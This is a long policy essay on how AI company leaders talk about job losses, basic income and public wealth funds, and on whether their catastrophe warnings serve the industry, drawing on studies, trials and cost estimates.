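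| Zuckerberg | July 2025: rivals would leave humanity living on "a dole" | August 2026: "more employment over time rather than less" |
| Musk | November 2025: work becomes optional in ten to twenty years | September 2026: jobs will change, as they always have |

Musk has changed his forecast the most. In 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that eventually nobody would need a job. In November 2025, at an investment forum in Washington, he compared future work to growing vegetables in the garden, which people do for pleasure even though they could buy them. At the White House he talked about the people once employed as "computers", who worked out bank interest and scientific calculations by hand until machines took over. Hilotin understood him to mean that demand for human labour could remain strong during the transition, but the example offers little reassurance, since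 nobody works as a human computer any more. The two forecasts are compatible if one describes the next few years and the other the distant future, but people choosing a career need to know when that transition will end.

Altman has changed his forecast more openly. In August 2025 he said that if he were graduating that year he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", though he still expected some kinds of jobs to disappear (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*). In February 2026 he accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but said the real effects would be "palpable" within a few years (Fortune, 2026). In May he told the head of an Australian bank that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on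 AI jobs apocalypse*). The same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned a Vatican conference of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale.

In TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, pointed out that Americans had come to feel quite negative about AI, which gave Altman a reason to sound optimistic besides any change in the evidence. Wildeford thought it hard to say whether Altman's forecast itself had changed.

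Amodei argues that as long as AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, the person doing the remaining 10 per cent becomes far more productive, and that 10 per cent can expand to employ almost everyone. He thinks this will stop working once AI is good and cheap enough, at which point "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He admits he has no clear answer to what should replace it. He worries less about people losing their sense of purpose, and points out that he enjoys swimming and video games without being the best at either.

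Zuckerberg replies that there will never be enough computing power to do everything. If AI can invent valuable new things, he argues, it would be wasteful to use it to automate existing jobs. But companies decide how to use AI based on their own profits, and replacing a clerk is much less risky than trying to invent a drug. Zuckerberg is more persuasive when he questions his rivals' motives. He writes that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future".

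### Four moves in two essays

Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in "The Intelligence Age" and *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- **Self-exemption.** The writer criticises prophets and then prophesies. Amodei says he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then goes on to predict that human lifespans could double.
- **Teleological naturalization**, which means presenting a technology as the next step in a history that was always heading there. Altman sums up years of research, rival theories and investment in three words: "deep learning worked".
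- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a problem and immediately plays it down. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that needs a company like his without advertising the company. Amodei hardly mentions Anthropic in an essay about wonders that only a firm of its kind could produce.

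Two rival companies with different cultures produced the same structure, so Barkett argues that the cause is probably the position they share. Both build a technology that few outsiders understand, under little regulation and with a lot of money at stake. Barkett acknowledges that the argument rests on two texts, offers no evidence about how readers responded, and lacks a comparison with a similar company that writes differently. Imitation and shared market pressures may also explain some of the resemblance.

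Some of the readings are also ungenerous. Barkett says that Amodei's admissions of doubt do nothing to narrow his claims, but Amodei says he is much less confident about democracy than about medicine. The criticism of the lamplighter example is fairer, because the example considers only the people who came later and leaves out the lamplighter who lost his job at fifty.

Zuckerberg's 2026 letter is a useful further test because Barkett didn't study it. Zuckerberg does present superintelligence as the next stage in a long history of progress, and he follows most of the risks he mentions with reassurance. But he claims explicitly, rather than implicitly, that Meta is indispensable. He calls it "the company primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone" and says that if other labs lead, the balance of power will favour large institutions. As PPC Land noticed, the letter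 never mentions advertising, which is how Meta makes its money.

Pérez-Urbina (2025) uses the term "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for excessive trust in technology as the solution to social problems. For *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina identified a wider group of 19 powerful people in AI, including company heads and investors, and collected 32 of their essays, articles and book chapters. Pérez-Urbina then analysed two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject, labelling individual sentences, for example as promising a utopia or admitting a risk. Pérez-Urbina scored each text by how far its expressions of the doctrine outweighed its criticisms of it, counting some labels double.

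Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a much better, even utopian, world with the idea that technology drives progress. All except Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged risks, but each then justified them, played them down or offered a technical fix. Five of the seven writers became more enthusiastic over time. For example, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote an article in 2020 about why AI needed regulation and one in 2025 about "a golden age of innovation".

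Pérez-Urbina describes the first pattern as utopian promise combined with inevitable progress, but the label for progress covered any sentence that called technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" source of progress. A writer can think technology is the main source of progress without thinking that any particular technology is inevitable, so ten out of 14 is probably too high a count of inevitability claims. The scores also depend on the weights Pérez-Urbina chose, and the study doesn't measure the texts' effects.

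The two studies disagree about *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett treats it as a more elaborate version of Altman's essay, "The Intelligence Age". Pérez-Urbina calls it "Benign Techno-Optimism" because it challenges the idea that progress is automatic and proposes political as well as technical solutions. Pérez-Urbina gives Altman's essay one of the highest scores for techno-optimism. Readers who compare the two essays will probably find Pérez-Urbina's distinction more convincing, although Pérez-Urbina also warns that a benign version could protect the industry from stronger criticism.

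### Why leaders talk this way

The simplest explanation is that they believe what they say. Amodei says he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". Someone promoting a product would say the same, so it helps to look at what people in the industry say privately. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who also interviewed Turner, has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. She told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that she asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and that there might not be many jobs left.

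Sun found a mixture of motives among researchers. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and some think it will arrive whatever they do. Others want to secure their own future in case automation creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose work nobody needs. She also met a few influential people who didn't much mind whether humans or machines ended up in charge, though she doesn't think this view is common.

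Her sources are anonymous and she didn't choose them at random, so her interviews can't show how many people hold each view, but they are good evidence that belief in the technology's power is sincere. They also cast doubt on the industry's reassurances, because the researchers she spoke to expected mass job losses within a few years, which is closer to Amodei's public position than to Altman's or Zuckerberg's in 2026.

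Another explanation is that the essays are meant for investors. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman had published "The Intelligence Age" to help OpenAI close a funding round of more than $6 billion, which it completed nine days later. TechSpot noted that Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, the 2025 letter in which he accused rivals of planning "a dole", shortly before Meta's quarterly results. The timing is weak evidence, because large technology companies are almost always about to raise money or report earnings. Investors also can't be the only audience. A company that could replace office workers could charge employers much of what they now pay in wages, so a chief executive who cared only about investors would have little reason to tell the public that the jobs are safe.

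Recruitment may be an underrated reason why AI leaders describe the change so hopefully. Sun points out that very few people can build the most advanced models, as their salaries show, and that what they admire influences where they work. In Silicon Valley, she says, "doomer" has become an insult for a timid person who would have opposed the industrial revolution, and this discourages young people from working on the risks. An essay about curing disease gives a talented researcher a reason to join that a rival can't match just by offering more money. This fits Boltanski and Chiapello's argument that firms have to offer excitement to the people they most need. Amodei writes that people need a hopeful vision "to rally" them.

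Barkett gives the fourth explanation, that the position of these companies pushes whoever leads them towards this kind of story. The other three are partly versions of it, because any company in that position needs investors and researchers, and anyone who thought the technology was a dead end would probably not end up in charge. But position can't be the whole explanation. Three of Pérez-Urbina's seven writers are investors who don't run AI labs, and one of them, Andreessen, wrote some of the most extreme texts. Among those who do run labs, Zuckerberg and Amodei have told the public almost opposite things about jobs.

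All four explanations probably contribute. The evidence that the leaders are sincere is strongest for their claims about how powerful AI will become, and weakest for their claims about how gently the change will go. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, objects that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

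### What the leaders got right

Events have supported these leaders' claims about the power of AI. Altman predicted in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which calculations are too hard for computers even to approximate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with the help of AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 solutions in the previous six months among the 100 open problems that mathematicians had discussed most, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

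There are signs of the same in physics. Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026). Each would typically take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars per calculation. This result falls short of "the discovery of all physics", but it should have surprised anyone who dismissed Altman's essay in 2024 as mere salesmanship.

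Medicine has moved more slowly than mathematics. Sun hears people ask why, if AI will cure all diseases, it has not yet cured cancer. This delay follows from Amodei's argument, because a computer can check a proof in hours, but a drug trial has to wait to see whether patients get better. The results in mathematics therefore support his claim that intelligence was scarce, but they do not show how much difference more of it will make in fields where experiments are slow.

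The case for very rapid economic growth starts from the same idea. Long-run growth depends on new ideas, and the supply of these is limited because so far only people have been able to produce them. If AI can do research, a richer economy can pay for more computers, which produce more ideas, which make the economy richer again. Part of this loop already exists. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Economists who take explosive growth seriously often discuss rates of around 30 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

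The main objection is that the slowest step sets the pace. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of which are trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take seven years. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that resist automation can keep a whole economy's growth moderate in the same way, even while machines become very good at all the others. Explosive growth is still a serious possibility, but its likelihood depends largely on how many such tasks there turn out to be. Robots would automate some of them, and Altman expected robots that can do tasks in the real world to begin arriving in 2027 at the earliest.

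### What has happened to jobs so far

Up to the spring of 2026, American statistics showed little sign that AI was displacing workers on a large scale. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, compared workers in jobs that AI could affect with other workers from the release of ChatGPT until March 2026. It found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations or in how long people stayed unemployed, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports, and the Brookings Institution reached a similar conclusion. Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI. On the jobs site Indeed, advertisements for software engineers were up more than 18 per cent on the year before, while advertisements overall were down 4.3 per cent.

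Companies were nevertheless cutting jobs and mentioning AI. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in the spring of 2026, after forecasting that it would spend at least $125 billion that year, largely on AI. A former chief AI officer at Microsoft told Axios that layoffs can help pay for AI, and that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any cut. If so, some of those workers lost their jobs to help pay for AI, not because AI could do their work.

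In November 2026, a more worrying report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring people, with layoffs contributing very little. Earlier studies may have missed it because a graduate who never gets a first job has no occupation for AI to have taken over.

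The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the timing supports that caution. The decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do much less office work than it can now. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020. AI could still explain much of what has happened since, because employers who expect it to do the work of junior staff may stop hiring them before it can.

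## Why do AI companies propose basic income and public wealth funds?

If AI does most paid work, people will need an income that does not come from a job. AI leaders have proposed two main ways to provide one. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets, and pays the returns to citizens or spends them on their behalf. Industry leaders disagree about both ideas. Zuckerberg accused his rivals of wanting to put humanity on "a dole", and Andreessen thinks a basic income would degrade people.

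Both ideas are much older than the computer. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed a national fund, financed by a tax on inheritances, that would pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Paine reasoned that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed everyone else compensation. He insisted that the payment was a right, not charity. Some of the AI leaders' proposals would also make payment a legal right, while others are gifts.

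### Altman's American Equity Fund

In "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay from March 2021, Altman predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero once powerful AI started doing that work. Governments could then no longer rely on taxing wages, so he proposed taxing companies and land. Each year, companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value to an "American Equity Fund", and landowners would pay in cash 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The fund would pay every adult a yearly dividend, partly in dollars and partly in shares.

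Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, to $160 trillion, and that the new taxes would reduce this by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion. A tax of 2.5 per cent would raise $3.4 trillion a year. Divided among 250 million adults, that is about $13,600 each, which Altman gave as $13,500.

The forecast for companies looks reasonable so far, since the American stock market was worth about $70 trillion by the end of 2025. The tax would be much harder to introduce. If shares return 7 per cent a year, a levy of 2.5 per cent takes more than a third of the return, and after ten years the original owners would have given up over a fifth of their company. Altman suggested starting with small payments and moving to the full system once the economy had grown by half.

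He called the coming changes "unstoppable" and offered "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one". The second phrase describes a political bargain in which the public gets a guaranteed income and stops objecting to unlimited private fortunes. Still, this is the most demanding plan any AI leader has published. It names specific taxes and rates that would have applied to OpenAI once it was large enough.

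### What people did with $1,000 a month

Altman also helped pay for a test of basic income. OpenResearch, a non-profit that began inside Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then led, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, with household incomes averaging about $30,000. From late 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

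Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the employment results in 2024. People who received $1,000 a month were two percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. They earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments, a drop of roughly 12 cents for every dollar they received. Their partners also worked fewer hours. Most of the time they freed up went to leisure, and the researchers found no sign that recipients had found better jobs as a result of the payments.

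The recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the difference disappeared by the second. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients went to the doctor and dentist more often but had no detectable improvement in physical health.

These results disappointed people who hoped that cash would transform lives, but they also give little support to the fear that everyone would stop working. They are less informative about an economy in which AI has taken the jobs, because the recipients knew that the money would end after three years, most of their neighbours received nothing, and nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. The trial is evidence of Altman's sincerity, because he backed it years before ChatGPT made him famous, and the researchers published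 findings that did little to help his case.

Alaska provides a better test of payments to everybody. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. One likely reason is that recipients spend the dividend locally, which creates work for others. But the payment is small, at $1,000 in 2025, so it cannot show what people would do with enough to live on.

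### From cash to ownership

By 2024 Altman was publicly considering whether people should receive "universal basic compute", a share of an AI system's computing capacity that they could use, sell or give away. In 2026 he moved further from cash alone towards ownership stakes, although his 2021 plan had already included shares. On 6 April that year OpenAI published a policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes a public wealth fund but no basic income. It includes cash only as part of a safety net that would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed set thresholds.

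According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the initial money for the national fund, which would invest "across the AI economy" and pay the returns directly to citizens. Ownership has a clear advantage over a payment that depends on taxing wages. About five-sixths of American federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes. If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, as the investor Vinod Khosla told Fortune it would, that revenue will shrink just as more people need help, while a fund that owns the machines will grow.

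A public wealth fund concentrated in AI would give every citizen a financial reason to oppose rules that reduce AI profits. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model, citizens' dividends might fall. Norway avoids a similar problem by investing its oil fund entirely abroad and in thousands of companies. Spreading the money widely would also protect citizens if AI shares crashed.

Two other ideas in OpenAI's paper would affect firms more directly: taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour working week (The Next Web, 2026). The Decoder reports that workers would lose no pay under the shorter week, and also mentions higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

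A tax on automated labour, or "robot tax", is difficult to define because a tax office can count robots on an assembly line but would struggle to decide how many clerks a piece of software replaces. A simpler argument for taxing machines more is that American taxes may encourage automation. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that these taxes took at least a quarter of the return to labour but only about 5 per cent of the return to equipment and software. An employer may therefore save money by automating a job even when the machine is no better than the worker. Raising taxes on equipment or lowering them on wages would reduce that incentive, and neither change would require a legal definition of a robot.

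People must produce a quarter more per hour to get as much done in a 32-hour week as in a 40-hour one. Some firms seem to manage it. Of 61 British organisations that tried a four-day week in 2022, 56 decided to continue after the trial. But they had volunteered, and many were small offices that could save time in meetings, which a hospital ward may not be able to do. Textile workers got the ten-hour day through an Act of Parliament after years of campaigning, whereas OpenAI suggests trials, which it could start with its own staff without a law.

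OpenAI's proposals do not commit it to anything. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the company's paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to choose among them. OpenAI promised research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

### Anthropic's unemployment thresholds

In June 2026, Anthropic's Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "enduring job displacement is undesirable and dangerous" and that people should do everything they can to minimise or prevent it. He gave priority to measures that keep people in work, such as wage insurance and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If wage insurance covered half of lost pay, a worker who lost a $60,000 job and found one that pays $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. Amodei accepted that such policies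 make markets less efficient, but expected gains from AI to make up for it.

He proposes basic income only if demand for labour falls permanently. He writes that "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund it. Those companies would presumably include his own. He does not suggest a rate.

The company published a framework alongside the essay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out three levels of disruption:

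- **At about 5 per cent unemployment,** the government would pay for training, offer wage insurance and reward firms that keep their workers. It would also open public investment accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies.
- **At 10 per cent,** it would expand unemployment insurance and add help for particular industries and for basic needs.
- **At unprecedented levels,** it would need new taxes to replace the income of much of the workforce, possibly through basic income, a public wealth fund or a distribution of shares.

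American unemployment was already about 4.5 per cent at the end of 2025, so the first level is close. The rate reached 10 per cent in 2009 and went higher in 2020. The third level is much further away. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for "unprecedented", but unemployment was about 25 per cent in 1933, so the word could mean anything above that. The unemployment rate would also miss some of the damage, because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work or lawyers who now drive taxis. Anthropic acknowledges this and says governments should also watch pay, workforce participation and labour's share of income.

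Opening the investment accounts to AI shares would give ordinary savers a stake in the industry's profits. It would also create new buyers for AI shares, five months before Anthropic sold its own to the public. Anthropic committed $350 million of its own money, or about $1.30 per American adult. None of it is income support; $200 million is for policy research and $150 million is for a fellowship programme.

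### High incomes and free shares

Musk's "universal high income" sounds more generous than any basic income, but he has not published a plan for it comparable to Altman's or Anthropic's. In October 2026 he made a more concrete offer, writing that he would give one of his SpaceX shares "to every kid in America" the following year, and that it would be the first of many. *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) values the gift at about $10.5 billion, based on 72 million people under 18 and a share price of $146. Musk did not explain who would count as a kid or whether recipients had to be citizens.

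Musk was responding to Anthropic, which had announced a fund of its own the day before. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund", which might make large donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations". The people the fund might help include workers who lose out to AI. He advised Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public.

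The two offers came at a convenient time, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and, according to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026), public reactions to AI were increasingly negative. A CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share* (2026), raised the question of whether the offers were damage control.

Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer that compares the announcement with the company's later stock market filing, reports that Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion when the company went public in November at $83 a share. The board may also add up to 2 per cent of the company each time the share price rises by half and stays there, starting at $124.50.

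So far, however, Anthropic has moved the shares into a company it wholly owns. According to the filing, as quoted by Token Runner, Anthropic's board will decide how to distribute the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The shares may go to a third party or the fund may sell them, but no rule sets a deadline for anyone outside Anthropic to receive anything.

Anthropic's board has some independence from the people who run the company. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote for the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the share sale, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. But the existing trustees choose new ones, so the public has no say at any stage.

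Both gifts can be compared with the annual tax Altman proposed in 2021, set at 2.5 per cent of a company's value. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offer price, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. The tax would have taken $35 billion in the first year, so the fund equals about two years of payments. SpaceX, which Egypt Independent valued at $2 trillion, would owe about $50 billion every year, nearly five times Musk's gift.

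| Proposal | Who pays | How much | Trigger | Binding on the company? | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's equity fund, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | About $13,500 per adult a year, after a decade | Full rates after 50% growth | Only if Congress passes it | A national fund |
| OpenAI's paper, April 2026 | AI companies in part; taxes on capital | Left open | Disruption thresholds for the safety net | No | A national fund |
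| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | AI companies or investors, through taxes | Left open for basic income | Unprecedented unemployment | Only the $350 million | Government |
| Musk's universal high income | No detailed plan | "High" | Abundance | No | No detailed plan |
| Musk's share gift, October 2026 | Musk | One share per child, about $146 | None; due in 2027 | A public promise | The children, on unknown terms |
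| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | Anthropic's shareholders | About $70 billion in shares | Share price, for additions | Shares set aside; payments optional | Anthropic's board |

The offers already under way are the smallest per person, and the company or its owner sets their terms. The plans that could support people for life depend on governments to pass them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a publicly controlled alternative, an American sovereign wealth fund, in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A Fortune headline put the payment at $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies.

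### What $12,000 a year would cost

If the United States paid each of its roughly 267 million adults $12,000 a year, the amount OpenResearch tested, the payments would total $3.2 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of what the American economy produces and roughly 60 per cent of what the federal government collected in 2025.

AI companies could not come close to paying this today. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026. If OpenAI gave all of it away and spent nothing on computers or staff, each adult would get about $187 a year. Anthropic's fund could give each adult a single payment of about $263. If the fund kept its shares and paid out 4 per cent of their value each year, each adult would get about $10.50 a year. To pay each adult $12,000 a year at that rate, a wealth fund would need $80 trillion, more than the American stock market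 was worth at the end of 2025. Paying $1,000 a year would require $6.7 trillion.

The $3.2 trillion figure overstates the burden, because many people would pay for their own basic income through higher taxes. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. The philosopher Karl Widerquist estimated in 2017 that a similar scheme, which also paid $6,000 for each child, would cost about a sixth of its headline price once these payments cancelled out. That sixth is the money that would move from richer households to poorer ones. The government would still have to collect the full amount, which would mean much higher tax rates on earnings.

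Proponents expect growth to make these proposals affordable. For example, a basic income might cost $3.2 trillion a year in an economy of $32 trillion. If the government collects 20 per cent of any extra output and spends all of it on the basic income, the economy must grow by half to cover the cost. If it collects 40 per cent, the economy must grow by a quarter.

| Growth per year | Years until affordable, taking 20% of extra output | Years until affordable, taking 40% |
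|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A basic income would be affordable almost immediately at the growth rates some economists discuss for advanced AI. At the usual rate, it would take a generation to become affordable, even if pensions, schools and hospitals got none of the extra revenue, and displaced workers would need the money in the meantime. AI could also eliminate jobs without producing much growth, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found with earlier automation.

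Growth makes a fixed payment easier to afford, but it also leaves the payment further behind everyone else's income. Today $12,000 is a tenth of output per adult, and it would be a twentieth if that output doubled. Keeping the payment at a tenth would cost a tenth of the economy however rich the country became. AI could therefore make it easy to keep people out of poverty without settling the argument over how income should be shared.

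### Do the proposals justify the companies' power?

In *AI, universal basic income, and power* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), the ethicist Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon argues that technology leaders who promote basic income present mass job displacement as settled and themselves as benefactors. In his account, the public then debates the size of the payment and forgets to ask who decided to automate the work. He draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "symbolic violence", a form of power that people submit to because they have come to see it as natural. Geoff Mulgan, a British policy scholar, goes further and calls the industry's talk of basic income a feint.

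Critics of the 2026 proposals make similar complaints. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objects that OpenAI presents itself as a responsible steward while it faces growing competition and prepares to sell shares. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's stock grants and Anthropic's public fund are band-aids* accuses AI bosses of offering "cold, hard cash" instead of dealing with job losses and AI's other harms.

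Bélisle-Pipon's argument fits some proposals better than others. In his 2021 essay, Altman calls the changes unstoppable and then discusses how to divide the proceeds, just as Bélisle-Pipon describes. Musk does much the same in proposing a universal high income. But OpenAI also proposes giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, and Anthropic wants policymakers to consider how fast firms introduce it. Both ideas imply that people can influence displacement, though Anthropic adds that some of it "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology".

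The argument also explains how talk of basic income could make people accept the companies' power, but doesn't measure whether it does. Such talk might even have the opposite effect, because a chief executive who says the country may need a basic income is also telling voters that his product may take their jobs, and some of them will want him stopped.

### Income without bargaining power

A more practical objection is that money doesn't replace the power that comes from being needed. Mill workers could stop the mill by striking, but people who live on a dividend have no work to withhold. "The Intelligence Curse," a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a version of this problem. It compares AI to oil in countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and so have little reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. A government that got most of its money from a few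 AI companies might likewise care more about those companies than about its voters.

Supporters of basic income, such as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, have long argued that a secure income instead increases bargaining power, because people can afford to refuse bad jobs. This is plausible as long as employers need workers, but being able to refuse a job gives no bargaining power to someone no employer wants to hire. Even for workers who are in demand, the OpenResearch results offer little support for the argument. Recipients did not end up in better jobs, although three years may be too short for people to change careers.

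Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend shows how far voting can protect people who have no bargaining power. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, reducing the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents could not strike against the fund, but in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore full dividends. The dividend has survived, though usually below what the old formula would have paid. Recipients of Musk's shares or Anthropic's distributions would not have a legislature to lobby or a governor to replace, as Alaskans did.

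### Filling a gap that governments left

The companies' defenders reply that somebody has to think about how to handle the disruption. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that governments have produced few ideas and have left the big questions to the companies causing it. The article says that anything the industry proposes will probably serve mainly its own interests, but still considers OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything from government. A useful policy is worth having even if its author has bad motives, and Congress could adopt the taxes and ignore the rest.

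Amodei's position is the hardest for critics to dismiss. He warns about job losses when reassurance would be better for business, calls lasting displacement undesirable and asks for taxes that would fall on his own company. He is also open about a political motive. He writes that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider anxiety about the economy, which will keep surfacing in such ways unless there are convincing answers. He wants to help displaced workers and also expects that doing so would make the public less hostile to his industry. Both motives can be genuine. For now, his request for taxes commits him to little, because he names no rate and the tax may never be needed. Lobbying records will be a better guide than essays because they show what a company asks lawmakers for.

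OpenAI's history is a reason to prefer binding commitments. In 2019 it voluntarily capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything above that would go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 the company reorganised, removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. That stake is worth more than Anthropic's entire fund, so the public may still benefit substantially. But the cap would have mattered most if OpenAI became as valuable as its leaders predict, and the company, its investors and two state attorneys general settled the change without a public vote.

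## Do the industry's warnings of catastrophe serve the same purpose?

When critics said that mills harmed children, Ure replied that the children looked like elves at play. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, often warn that their own products could escape human control, so they don't appear to be defending their industry. On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for a law that would let the American government block new models. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summed up the companies' message as a plea to stop them.

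Many critics think the industry is defending itself even when it warns of catastrophe. Some say companies use the warnings to advertise how powerful their technology is, because investors will pay a lot for a share in something that could bring down the internet. Others say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. A third group says the companies want rules that only large firms can afford to follow. People often make these claims together, but each needs different evidence, and the last two conflict, because a company that wanted lawmakers to ignore it would not ask them for a law.

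### Mulgan's seven moves

The fullest version of the case comes from Geoff Mulgan, who called the industry's talk of basic income a feint. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, starts from a contradiction. To raise money, AI leaders have to stress how much their technology will change the world, but the more it will change, the less sense it makes to leave private companies in charge of it. He thinks they escape the contradiction with seven moves:

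- They distract, by paying for ethics centres and research on model safety in place of legislation.
- They amplify talk of human extinction, which takes journalists and politicians away from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright.
- They mystify AI. Altman has called it a "magic intelligence in the sky".
- They feint, by calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private.
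- They co-opt governments by getting their own people into key places.
- They threaten to take investment away from countries that resist.
- They block any new institution that could offset their power, and offer summits and expert panels instead.

Mulgan's examples show that companies have done the kinds of things he lists, but not that they issue warnings to distract people. His example of amplifying is a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, after which Hassabis, Musk and others signed an open letter about keeping AI beneficial. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the physicist Max Tegmark also attended, and neither had an AI company to protect. In August 2026 Mulgan could still write that such statements were vague and that nothing followed from them, but within a month Amodei had published a much more specific one.

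### Do the warnings sell the product?

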